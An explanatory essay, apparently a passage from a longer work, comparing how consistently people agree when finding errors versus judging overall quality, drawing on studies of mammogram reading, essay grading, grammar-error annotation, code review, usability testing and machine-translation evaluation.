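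The same trade-off applies to mammograms. Suppose two radiologists make errors independently, each missing 30% of cancers and wrongly flagging 20% of healthy women. If either can trigger further tests, together they miss 9% of cancers and wrongly flag 36% of healthy women. In practice, two readers tend to notice the same obvious cancers and worry about the same harmless spots, so together they probably miss more than 9% of cancers and flag fewer than 36% of healthy women. A second reader also doesn't remove the effect of low prevalence, because both readers face it. Programmes can limit false alarms by having someone settle the disputed cases, but this relies on confirming whether a suspected fault is real, and the lung radiologists often disagreed about that too.

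Asking for a second opinion only when the first reader is unsure takes less work. Elmore and colleagues' pathologists said they would want one for 36% of their diagnoses. They matched the reference on 63% of these and 82% of the others. Second opinions would therefore have covered slightly more than half of the diagnoses that differed from the reference, leaving about 800 without one.

An AI system can also assist the first reader, and the 2022 comparison of BI-RADS ratings included readings with and without one. Of the breasts that the expert considered suspicious or worse, radiologists rated 29% as normal or benign without the AI system and 24% with it. Of the breasts that the expert considered normal or benign, they rated 6% as suspicious or worse without the system and 4% with it. Because false alarms fell too, the system didn't reduce misses simply by making radiologists more willing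 to raise an alarm.

The AI system helped much less with the middle of the scale. Radiologists matched the expert's "probably benign" rating only 26% of the time without the system and 29% with it. The comparison couldn't show whether AI assistance counteracts the prevalence effect, because nearly a fifth of the breasts were suspicious or worse, many times the rate of cancer in ordinary screening.

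## Do examiners agree more on errors than on grades?

Researchers have measured how much teachers agree when they grade essays and when they correct the mistakes in them. Most of this evidence is about agreement rather than accuracy.

### Grades with and without training

Readers without a common standard agree poorly about essays. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Diederich and colleagues left the grading uncontrolled to find out how opinions differ. The median correlation between two readers was .31, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades.

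The 94% figure depends heavily on the number of readers, which is partly why it sounds worse than the correlation of .31. If grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, 53 readers with a correlation of .31 would typically give a middling paper about eight different grades. With a correlation of .6, they would still give it six or seven.

More than half of the variation in grades was random or specific to individual readers. Most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought", groups of readers who shared a standard, so the readers disagreed partly about what makes writing good.

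Trained raters agree far more. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) gives figures for 5,128 essays that students wrote in 2020 and 2021 for the ACT, an American college admissions test. Two raters scored four aspects of each essay from 1 to 6. The table shows weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Aspect of the essay | Same score from both raters | Weighted kappa |
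|---|---|---|
| Ideas and analysis | 68.0% | .83 |
| Development and support | 68.4% | .83 |
| Organisation | 68.4% | .83 |
| Language use and conventions | 68.1% | .81 |

The correlations are almost identical to the weighted kappas, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference from Diederich's .31. Training may not fully explain it, though, because the ACT essays all came from the same kind of test.

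The raters agreed no more on language and conventions, where grammar and spelling count, than on the quality of the ideas. If people agreed more readily on errors than on merit, the raters should have agreed most on language. Kappa was slightly lower for language, but this probably means little because the language scores were also a little less spread out.

School exams in England show a much larger difference between subjects. Exam boards there check each examiner's marking by secretly including answers that senior examiners have already marked. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used about 16 million of these checks from 2017 to estimate how often candidates receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would give them. The probability was .96 for one mathematics qualification and .52 for one in English language and literature. In every subject, more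 than 95% of candidates would receive the senior examiners' grade or one next to it.

Mathematics examiners mostly check particular steps and answers, while English examiners judge merit, so the gap suggests that narrow questions with definite answers help examiners agree. But mathematics examiners identify correct steps as well as wrong ones, so the gap doesn't show that faults are easier to agree on than successes. English examiners may also give different marks that are equally defensible. Experience evidently doesn't remove the disagreement, since examiners have an average of ten years' experience, according to Ofqual, which regulates these exams.

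### Errors in learners' sentences

Researchers who build grammar checkers need people to mark errors in sentences by learners of English. In *Native Judgments of Non-Native Usage*, Tetreault and Chodorow (2008) had two native speakers judge prepositions, such as the "to" in "we arrived to the station". Both raters had done similar work before and practised on 2,000 examples. Each preposition was already highlighted, so they didn't have to search for errors. Excluding passages with other mistakes left 1,336 prepositions that both raters had judged.

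| | Rater 2: error | Rater 2: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: error** | 60 | 26 |
| **Rater 1: correct** | 37 | 1,213 |

The raters agreed on 95% of the prepositions, mainly because most prepositions were correct. When one rater called a preposition correct, the other agreed 97% of the time, compared with 66% when one rater marked an error. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .63.

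This can't be compared directly with the ACT's weighted kappa of .83, because the raters judged only about 7% of the prepositions to be wrong. It is fairer to compare it with how well the ACT raters would agree on which essays are in the worst 7%. If essay quality follows a bell curve and raters' errors are equally large at every level, their scores imply a kappa of about .64 for that decision. By this estimate, trained raters agreed about as well on whether a preposition was wrong as on whether an essay was among the worst 7%.

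Disagreement of this size can distort the evaluation of a grammar checker. Tetreault and Chodorow tested one on another 2,000 prepositions that two people had judged. By one person's judgements, 78% of the errors it flagged were real, compared with 68% by the other's.

Annotators who have to correct everything wrong with a sentence have more opportunities to disagree. For *Annotating ESL Errors*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2010) had three native speakers correct learners' sentences, then gave 100 of each annotator's corrected sentences to the other two, mixed with new sentences. On average, the second annotator further changed 37% of the corrected sentences. One annotator changed about 19% of colleagues' sentences and another about 58%, so their thresholds for what needed correcting were very different.

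Kappa was between .16 and .40 for whether a corrected sentence needed more work. These values probably understate how well the annotators would agree on ordinary sentences, because somebody had already removed the obvious errors. Rozovskaya and Roth also point out that disagreements accumulate. If two people disagree on each kind of error with probability 1/4, independently, the chance that they disagree on at least one of *n* kinds is

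1 − (3/4)ⁿ

which is 44% for two kinds and 76% for five. A verdict on a whole sentence can therefore be unreliable even if the judgements behind it are fairly reliable.

Later researchers repeated the experiment in other languages. *UA-GEC* (2021) reports that two annotators of Ukrainian left 64% and 75% of each other's corrected sentences unchanged. After one annotator's corrections, the other still found an error rate of 2.9%, compared with 7.1% in the original text. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) found that annotators accepted 83% of corrected Czech sentences, and it cites an average of 80% for Russian. The texts and annotators differed too much to rank the languages meaningfully, but in all four a second person wanted to change a substantial share of the sentences.

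### One sentence, ten corrections

People can agree that a sentence is faulty and still correct it differently. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers correct the same 50 essays by university students in Singapore. One sentence began "To put it in the nutshell". Six annotators changed "the" to "a", two shortened the phrase to "In a nutshell", one wrote "In summary" and one left it unchanged.

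According to the same sentence, people "should have the obligation" to tell relatives about their "genetic testing result". The annotators wrote four versions of the first phrase and five of the second. Combined with the four openings, these allow 80 different sentences (4 × 4 × 5), so it's unsurprising that no two annotators wrote the same one.

Even a single missing word can have several good answers. Someone can sit at, on, near or by the beach, depending on what the writer means. Tetreault and Chodorow removed one preposition from each of 200 encyclopaedia sentences and asked two native speakers to fill the gaps. The two speakers chose the same word 76% of the time, and where their choices differed from the original, they also fitted.

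However, Bryant and Ng's annotators also differed over how much needed correcting. One made 2,391 corrections and another 5,560, or about 8 and 18 per 100 words. Even if the longer list had included every correction on the shorter one, their overlap would have been only .60.

Bryant and Ng scored each annotator against the others, counting a match only when both made the same correction to the same words. Their measure runs from 0 to 100 and penalises unmatched corrections more heavily than omissions. Annotators averaged 46 when scored against one other annotator. The average rose to 73 when Bryant and Ng scored each sentence against the best match among nine other annotators. It rose partly because this method recognised alternative corrections and partly because it gave a better chance of finding an equally strict annotator.

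Annotators agreed much more on errors with only one obvious correction. Scored against nine colleagues, they reached nearly 90 for noun number and subject–verb agreement, where the correction is usually to add or remove an "s". They scored lowest for word choice, word order and conjunctions. They also differed less on the number of simpler errors. Each annotator made 95 to 162 corrections for subject–verb agreement, compared with 211 to 755 for prepositions.

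Agreement on an error also depends on how precisely people have to describe it. Tetreault and Chodorow's raters put 59 of the 60 prepositions they both rejected into the same category, but the only categories were unnecessary prepositions and wrong ones. Bryant and Ng mention that people who mark errors in machine translations often agree on roughly where an error is but not on exactly which words it includes.

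### Comparing essays in pairs

Examiners can also judge merit without giving grades. In *comparative judgement*, a teacher decides which of two essays is better, much as a labeller does with two AI answers. *Comparative judgement in education research* explains how a statistical model converts many of these choices, made by several teachers, into a score for each essay. An essay scores highly if it beats other essays that usually win. As with any ranking, differences in how strict the teachers are don't affect the result.

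Comparative judgement can be very reliable, but it needs a lot of judgements. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*.

| Reliability of the scores | Comparisons per essay | Total for 100 essays |
|---|---|---|
| .70 | 10 to 14 | 500 to 700 |
| .90 | 26 to 37 | 1,300 to 1,850 |

The totals are half what one might expect because each comparison involves two essays. For the ACT, averaging two trained raters' scores should give a reliability of about .91 and takes only 200 readings per 100 essays. Comparisons are quick and don't need a detailed marking scheme, but their high reliability comes largely from the number of judgements, so it isn't evidence that teachers easily agree on individual choices.

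The usual reliability coefficient can also be too high. It uses a single set of comparisons to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) examines 101 datasets and concludes that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. It also finds that the coefficient is a reasonable substitute for agreement between raters, but recommends a threshold of .8 instead of the customary .7.

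The risk of overestimation is greater with *adaptive pairing*, in which software chooses each new pair using the results so far, typically matching essays that seem about equally good. Suppose two essays are equally good, but one wins its first comparison by luck and the other loses. The software then pairs the first with other winners and the second with other losers. Each may win half of its remaining comparisons, but the model gives the lucky essay a higher score because its opponents seem stronger. This difference in scores comes from luck, but it can raise the coefficient as if it were a real difference in quality.

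Choosing pairs at random avoids this problem. But *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that the coefficient can also be too high when raters have different standards, as Diederich's readers did.

### Checklists in clinical exams

Clinical exams allow a closer comparison between specific and overall judgements because examiners can score the same performance both ways. An examiner might watch a trainee treat a simulated patient, tick off the required steps on a checklist, and also rate the performance as a whole. Because the steps are already listed, spotting omissions takes less searching than finding errors in an essay.

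*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found 45 studies of simulated exams that used both methods. Average reliability between raters was .81 for checklists and .78 for global ratings, a difference well within the margin of error. Global ratings were more consistent from one task to another (.80, against .69 for checklists), which matters if an exam is meant to measure general competence.

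Results vary widely between studies. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, eight raters assessed videos of 22 doctors. The intraclass correlation was only .30 for whether the doctors had performed the checklist's steps correctly and .39 for whether they had done so in time, compared with .49 for a broader rating of clinical competence. By contrast, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* reports reliability above .9 for both methods in simulated paediatric emergencies, and emphasises careful design and rater training. Assessing a required step can still involve judgement. Two examiners may both see a doctor open a patient's airway but disagree about whether the doctor did it correctly.

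### Training and averaging

Overall, error marking doesn't produce better agreement than grading, except for narrow errors with clear rules. Training seems to matter more than whether people look for errors or judge quality. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with English teaching experience worked through three batches of text, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each. Their agreement on the type of error rose from 63% to 76%, and Krippendorff's alpha from .60 to .79. Agreement on exactly which words to highlight rose from 18% to 54%. Some of this improvement may come only from adopting shared conventions.

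Averaging can partly replace training. If one reader's grades have reliability *r*, and readers' errors are independent, the average of *k* readers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With Diederich's correlation of .31 between readers, the average of five readers' grades would have a reliability of .69, and the average of eleven would reach .83, about the same as a single trained ACT rater. Automated scoring can benefit from averaging too. ACT's scoring software was trained on the combined scores of human raters on thousands of essays, so many of the raters' errors cancelled out. For ideas and analysis, its weighted kappa with each human rater was .85, slightly higher than the .83 between the humans.

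But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that strong language models' overall scores agreed fairly well with human scores (weighted kappa of about .6), but that the models were consistently harsher than people on grammar and conventions.

Lists of errors are harder to combine than grades, because someone has to decide how many raters must object before something counts as an error. Tetreault and Chodorow's 1,336 prepositions include 123 errors if one rater's objection is enough, but 60 if both must object.

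## Do code reviewers find the same defects, and do they agree on code quality?

Most software teams have a colleague read each proposed change to a program before they adopt it. In this *code review*, the reviewer looks for bugs, which is fault finding. The reviewer also judges the code's *maintainability*, meaning how easily other programmers will be able to understand and change it later, which is mostly a matter of merit. The reviewer then votes for or against merging the change, which is a pass or fail verdict. Unlike with essays and manuscripts, people can often settle a dispute about a bug by running the program.

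### Finding security flaws

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none of them found all seven. We can't infer much from that alone, because even if each developer had a 60% chance of finding each flaw, there would be a 43% chance that nobody found all seven. But *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, describes the reviewers' effectiveness as relatively low. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Like the radiologists who read mammograms, they seem to have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

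Braz and colleagues tested whether developers overlook flaws or fail to recognise them. They had 146 developers, most with at least three years' professional experience, review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each developer's copy contained one of two flaws, assigned at random. In both, the program failed to check user input. One flaw was SQL injection, a standard textbook example, in which the program pasted the input straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in commands of their own. The other let employees buy a negative number of extra holiday days and so receive money instead of paying it.

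After the review, Braz and colleagues warned the developers that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

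The warning told the developers that a flaw existed, but they still had to locate it, so the task fell between fault finding and fault confirmation. It helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection. Many of them could therefore recognise the flaw but hadn't been looking for it. A few had noticed it the first time but hadn't been sure it was a problem. The warning helped only 13% of those who had missed the negative number.

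The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 developers found in the first review, but nobody found it on the second look. This suggests that the warning worked by directing attention to security, not by giving people more time.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly. They randomly assigned 150 developers to four groups and had them all review a change with two security flaws. The code wrote sensitive user data to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

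| Instructions | Developers | Found the data leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a short checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Developers were much more likely to find security problems when asked to look for them, and adding a checklist made no significant further difference. By the coverage formula for several referees, about four reviewers without the instruction would together be as likely to find the use of MD5 as one reviewer with it. The COBPeer checklist's advantage over journals' usual peer review may likewise have come partly from asking reviewers to look at particular areas.

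Instructions also affect whether reviewers find the same defects. If we pick two developers at random from the same group and at least one of them found the use of MD5, the chance that both did is 12% in the group without security instructions and 44% in the group that received only the instruction to look for security problems. Reviewers with identical opinions about security could therefore report very different defects because they were looking for different things.

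More than half of the reviewers who used the tailored checklist missed the data leak, even though the checklist covered both flaws. Lack of knowledge was a common reason for missing the use of MD5. One developer with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice, so a reviewer can see the relevant line and still not recognize the fault.

### Estimating how many defects remain

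Overlap between reviewers can also help a team decide whether to review a program again. According to one literature review, software inspections find only 57% of defects on average, so a team needs some idea of how many are left. It can get one from *capture-recapture* estimation, which biologists developed to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

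Suppose reviewer A finds 10 defects and reviewer B, working separately, finds 8, of which 4 are also on A's list. B has found 4 of A's 10 defects, which suggests that B finds about 40% of whatever is there. If B's 8 defects are 40% of the total, the total is 20:

estimated total = (A's defects × B's defects) / shared defects = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The two reviewers have found 14 different defects between them (10 + 8 − 4), so about 6 remain.

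With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. It would have been 40 if A and B had shared only 2 defects, and about 13 if they had shared 6. It also depends on how the person comparing the lists matches defects. If they decide that one of the four shared defects is two different problems, the estimate rises to about 27. False alarms also raise it, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap.

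Like the coverage formula, this one assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, so its estimate is too low when the defects reviewers have in common are mostly obvious ones. In the earlier example of a manuscript with three conspicuous flaws and six obscure ones, each referee finds 2.6 flaws on average, and two referees share about 1.4. The formula then gives a total of 4.9 flaws, when the true number is 9. The two referees together find 3.8 on average, so an editor would think that only about one was left when there were about five.

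Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, confirm that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the estimates are therefore too low. They propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

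Some versions allow for differences in how easy defects are to find. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations recommended one of these, which uses a technique called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife starts with the number of different defects found and adds an allowance based on how many of them only one reviewer found:

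estimated total = *D* + *f* × (*k* − 1) / *k*

Here *D* is the number of different defects, *f* is the number that appear on only one list, and *k* is the number of reviewers. For A and B, the formula gives 14 + 10 × 1/2 = 19. For the manuscript with nine flaws, it gives about 5.0 with two referees and 6.6 with four. More referees bring the estimate closer to the true number, but it is still too low.

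### The evaluator effect in usability testing

Usability testers watch people use a website or program, or inspect it themselves, and list whatever might cause users trouble. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions, so differences in their findings couldn't come from watching different users.

| | All 93 problems | Severe problems |
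|---|---|---|
| Found by all four evaluators | 20% | 41% |
| Found by only one | 46% | 22% |
| Found by the average evaluator | 49–57% | 65–74% |

The last row follows from the other two, and it is a range because the published figures don't separate problems found by two evaluators from those found by three. It somewhat overstates recall because it leaves out the unknown number of problems that all four missed. The evaluators found severe problems more consistently than minor ones, which supports the idea that people agree best on serious failures. As with the most suspicious mammograms, this may be because the problems are more visible, since one that stops a user completely is easy to see on video.

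Evaluators also disagreed about which problems were most severe. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, each of the four evaluators chose the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, including those found by the other three. No problem appeared on all four lists. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because unanimity is hard to reach. If each evaluator had chosen five problems at random from the same ten and five from the remaining 83, the chance that no problem made all four lists would still be roughly even.

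Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001) later reviewed 11 studies of three common methods and found this *evaluator effect* in all three, among novices and experienced evaluators. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. That range is too wide to quote a typical figure for agreement on usability problems without saying which system people evaluated and how.

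The disagreement is even greater when professionals work as they normally would. In CUE-4, one of a series of comparative studies, 17 experienced teams evaluated the website of a New York hotel and reported 340 different problems. Only nine of these were reported by more than half of the teams, while 205 (60%) were reported by only one team each. The teams rated 61 of those 205 as serious or critical. The simple jackknife would put the total number of problems at more than 500, though some that only one team reported may not have been real.

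The CUE-4 teams used very different methods and amounts of time, which may explain some of the variety. CUE-9, a later study in the series, removed this explanation by giving 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car-rental website. Molich reports that together they found more than 200 problems, but each professional found mostly different ones, and they often disagreed widely about severity. Only a few problems appeared in more than half of the reports.

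People who compare such lists also disagree about which problems are the same. One evaluator might write that users can't find the price and another that the booking page is confusing, after both saw the same user give up at the same moment. Some of the evaluator effect therefore comes from how researchers match the descriptions. They have the same difficulty when they compare referees' criticisms, but much less when they plant a known flaw in a program and check who reports it.

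### Judging maintainability

Developers disagree about code quality as well as about defects. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, asked 70 professionals to rate Java files from nine software projects. The raters used a four-point scale to say how far they agreed that the code was easy to read, easy to understand, complex, in need of splitting up and maintainable overall. The final dataset covers 519 files, each with at least three valid ratings.

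When two people rated the same file, their answers differed on at least one question 73% of the time. This figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because a one-point difference on any of the five questions counts as disagreement. If answers to the five questions were unrelated, two people who matched on each question 77% of the time would still differ on at least one 73% of the time. The actual match rate per question is probably lower than 77%, since the answers tend to go together. For example, a developer who finds code hard to understand will usually also call it hard to maintain.

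Larger disagreements were less common. The answers differed by more than one point per question on average in 17% of pairs, and by more than two points in about 1%. Schnappinger and colleagues examined one file with nearly opposite ratings. It mixed simple and complex methods (the separate procedures that make up the code) and had unclear variable names but good documentation. Both raters could defend their answers. In 24 other cases, two people gave identical answers to the four specific questions but different overall ratings, much as grant reviewers can agree on a proposal's weaknesses and still score it differently.

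Among colleagues at one company, only 10% of pairs had large disagreements. This may be because colleagues share standards, much as training leads essay raters to agree, or because they are familiar with the same kind of software. Other groups of raters showed no such difference.

The ratings don't show whether developers agree more on bad code than on good code. When the individual ratings were combined into final labels, 78% of files were labeled maintainable, so raw agreement would probably be higher for good code, just as it is for acceptance at journals that accept most papers.

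Researchers have found that developers also have low agreement when they look for specific signs of poor design, known as *code smells*, instead of rating maintainability as a whole. An overlong method is a code smell because it makes the program harder to change, even if the program works perfectly. Identifying a smell can involve a judgement of degree, such as how long a method has to be before it is too long.

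### Severity labels and merge votes

People who agree that a bug exists may still disagree about how severe it is. Public bug trackers let us test this, because several people often report the same bug and each report carries a severity label, such as "critical" or "minor". In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) examined duplicate reports from three large open-source projects, OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse, and found that about 51% of the duplicates had inconsistent labels.

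How bad 51% disagreement is depends on how often people use each label. If five labels were equally common, two people choosing at random would disagree 80% of the time, so 51% would be a clear improvement. But if 70% of reports carried one label and the other four split the rest equally, two people choosing at random at those rates would disagree only 49% of the time. The people reporting a bug may also have experienced it differently. One user may lose an afternoon's work to a crash that is a minor nuisance to another, so both labels could be reasonable.

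Votes on whether to merge a change have a similar problem, because the share of split votes alone can't show whether reviewers agree more than chance would predict. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) studied OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities whose reviewers can give a proposed change a positive or negative score. Between 15% and 37% of the proposals studied received both kinds. If 85% of votes were positive, two reviewers voting at random would split on about 26% of proposals (2 × .85 × .15), which is near the middle of that range.

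A negative vote also needn't mean the reviewer thinks the code is bad. According to a summary of the study in the programme of ICSE (2021), a software-engineering conference, projects often merge even the most divisive proposals after discussion and careful revision, and timing plays a part. A reviewer may vote against a change and later vote for a corrected version. A merge vote therefore differs from a journal referee's final recommendation, and a split vote can reflect disagreement about what to fix first.

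### Faults that a test can demonstrate

Developers can confirm some bugs with a test instead of relying on opinion. The holiday program, for example, accepts a negative number of days. It calculates the price as the number of days, times a factor for the employee's seniority, times 10. A reviewer who suspects a problem can write a short test that tries to buy −5 days and checks that the program rejects the purchase. With a seniority factor of 2, the program calculates a price of −100 and pays the employee, so the test fails, as it will for anyone who runs it on the same code.

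Confirming this fault is nearly mechanical and requires only one judgement, whether the program *should* refuse, since a company might want to let employees sell back their holiday. By contrast, the scientists who assessed criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals had no test to run, and they often disagreed about which criticisms were mistaken.

Tests also make false alarms quicker to dismiss. Developers who report more real flaws tend to report more false ones, so a team that wants to catch most flaws has to sort through many mistaken reports. If each report comes with a test meant to fail because of the flaw, a colleague can run it and discard the report if the test passes. But someone still has to think of trying a negative number, and 45 of the 66 developers who reviewed that code did not, even after the warning.

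Many faults don't show up in ordinary tests. A program that protects passwords with MD5 still accepts the right passwords and rejects the wrong ones, so its log-in tests will pass. A reviewer who knows that MD5 is weak can point to published attacks, and a colleague can check them, but this takes more knowledge than running a test. No test can settle whether a variable name is clear or a method is too long, so a team has to rely on its reviewers' judgement or agree on a rule.

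## What happens when the same machine-written text is judged both ways?

Most of the comparisons so far used different judges or different items for each question. Researchers who evaluate machine-written text come closer to a fair test, because they often have the same text judged in several ways, sometimes by the same people. Machine translation researchers have done this the longest.

### Marking errors in a translation

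Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the standard method of marking errors in translations. An annotator highlights each error in a segment, usually a sentence or short paragraph, and labels it with a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors may mislead the reader, while minor ones are noticeable but don't change the meaning. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gave 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation mistakes and 25 for a segment too garbled to mark. A segment's score is the sum of its points, averaged over the annotators, so lower scores are better.

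*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a system translated "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" into German with cabbages instead of collards and lard instead of chard. An MQM annotator might mark the lard as a major mistranslation and the cabbages as a minor one, for a score of 5 + 1 = 6. A second annotator who marked the same two words but considered both errors major would give 10. The sum can also count one mistake twice. In another example, the system chose the wrong German verb for "entered", which also made the auxiliary verb wrong, and the annotator marked both.

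There are three main alternatives. In direct assessment, annotators rate the whole segment from 0 to 100 without marking errors. In a side-by-side choice, they pick the better of two translations. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues introduced, they highlight errors as major or minor, without naming a type, and then rate the segment from 0 to 100. The ESA annotator gave the sentence about collards a 17.

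### Choosing the better translation

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. To put the results on one scale, Song and colleagues converted every judgement into "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

| How the annotators judged | Chinese to English | English to German |
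|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | .22 | .23 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | .25 | .36 |
| Choosing the better translation without marking errors | .24 | .24 |

Annotators agreed with each other no more when they marked errors in one translation at a time than when they simply chose the better of two. Marking errors in two translations side by side produced the most agreement, but the advantage was substantial only for English to German, where the test had just 104 segments. The annotators also marked the single translations a year before they did the other two tasks, so practice may have raised agreement on the later tasks. Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

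Experts disagreed about as much in a smaller test in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024). For each of 40 passages, six experts chose between a professional's translation and GPT-4's. On average, two experts picked the same translation 62% of the time, or about .24 after correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance. Reviewers who ranked pairs of conference papers agreed almost as often (61%).

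The method also affects which translation wins. Song and colleagues had the same three annotators judge each pair both ways, then averaged their judgements. Marking errors in each translation separately gave the same result as choosing directly between the two for only 57% of the Chinese pairs and 54% of the German ones. Chance alone would produce about 40% agreement if each translation in a pair were equally likely to win.

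Some of this inconsistency came from missed errors. When two translations of a sentence contained the same mistake, annotators who saw them separately marked it in both only 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. Annotators who saw them side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. The second translation helped them notice the mistake or reminded them to mark it again, presumably without changing their view of what counts as an error.

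### Rating a translation as a whole

Professional translators can rank translation systems about as well with simple ratings as with error marks. Freitag and colleagues compared ten sources of translations, including human translators, for each of two language pairs. For each pair, one group of six professionals marked errors using MQM, and a separate group rated segments from 0 to 6. For English to German, the two rankings differed only in the order of the sixth and seventh systems. For Chinese to English, the only difference was a tie for fifth place in the ratings.

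The choice of raters made a much bigger difference. When crowd workers rated Chinese-to-English translations on the same 0–6 scale, they ranked one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both at the top with either method. The professionals also varied in how strictly they marked errors. Among those who marked Chinese translations, the average penalty per segment ranged from 3.5 to 6.3 points, and the penalty for fluency alone from 0.33 to 1.13.

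The two professional groups agreed less about individual segments. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of scores put pairs of items in the same order, was about .5. Tau is 1 when the orders match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, a tau of .5 would mean that the two groups put 75% of pairs in the same order.

Kocmi and colleagues tested whether a rating captures anything the marked errors leave out. They had two groups of annotators use ESA on English-to-German translations and compared their judgements with experts' earlier MQM scores for the same segments.

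| Judgement | Kendall's tau with the experts' MQM scores |
|---|---|
| ESA rating | .23 and .25 |
| Score calculated from the same annotators' marks | .17 and .24 |
| Direct rating without marking errors | .21 |
| New round of MQM by other professionals | .19 |

In both ESA groups, the rating matched the experts' scores at least slightly better than the annotators' own error marks did. A direct rating did about as well as a second round of MQM, although the comparison with earlier MQM scores should have favoured MQM. But direct ratings were clearly worse for ranking the systems. ESA and the second round of MQM each ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems as the experts did.

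A test with planted errors supports the same conclusion. Kocmi and colleagues replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, such as "squirrels tense". ESA annotators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time, but they rated the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases. If the annotators who didn't mark the nonsense had chosen at random which version to rate lower, the second figure would have been about 78%. Some of them therefore probably noticed the damage and lowered their rating without marking it, which means a list of marked errors can leave out problems that affected the rating.

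It is harder to say which method is more consistent. Different groups agreed more when using ESA (Kendall's tau of .25) than when using MQM (.12), but one of the two MQM groups had marked six times as many errors as the other. When the same annotators repeated the work two months later, MQM was more consistent by Kendall's tau (.21 against .15) but less consistent by ordinary correlation (.19 against .40). A typical annotator spent 34 seconds on a segment with ESA and 49 with MQM.

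### Agreement on words, segments and systems

People can disagree about which words are wrong and still rank two systems the same way. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured agreement both on the marked text and on which of two translations of a segment scored better. Professional translators first marked errors from scratch, then reviewed and edited either their own marks or a colleague's.

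| | First pass | After review |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlap between marked text** | | |
| Chinese to English | .31–.32 | .36–.37 |
| English to German | .32–.35 | .38–.39 |
| **Same translation better, or both a tie** | | |
| Chinese to English | 53–54% | 57% |
| English to German | 57–58% | 65–66% |

The overlap figures aren't comparable with the percentages, though they look worse, because two people picking winners at random would agree up to half the time but would rarely mark the same words if they marked text at random. With other statistics, the comparison can reverse. For Freitag's English-to-German data, Yan and colleagues calculated a kappa of .21 for the segments and an alpha of .46 for the marked text.

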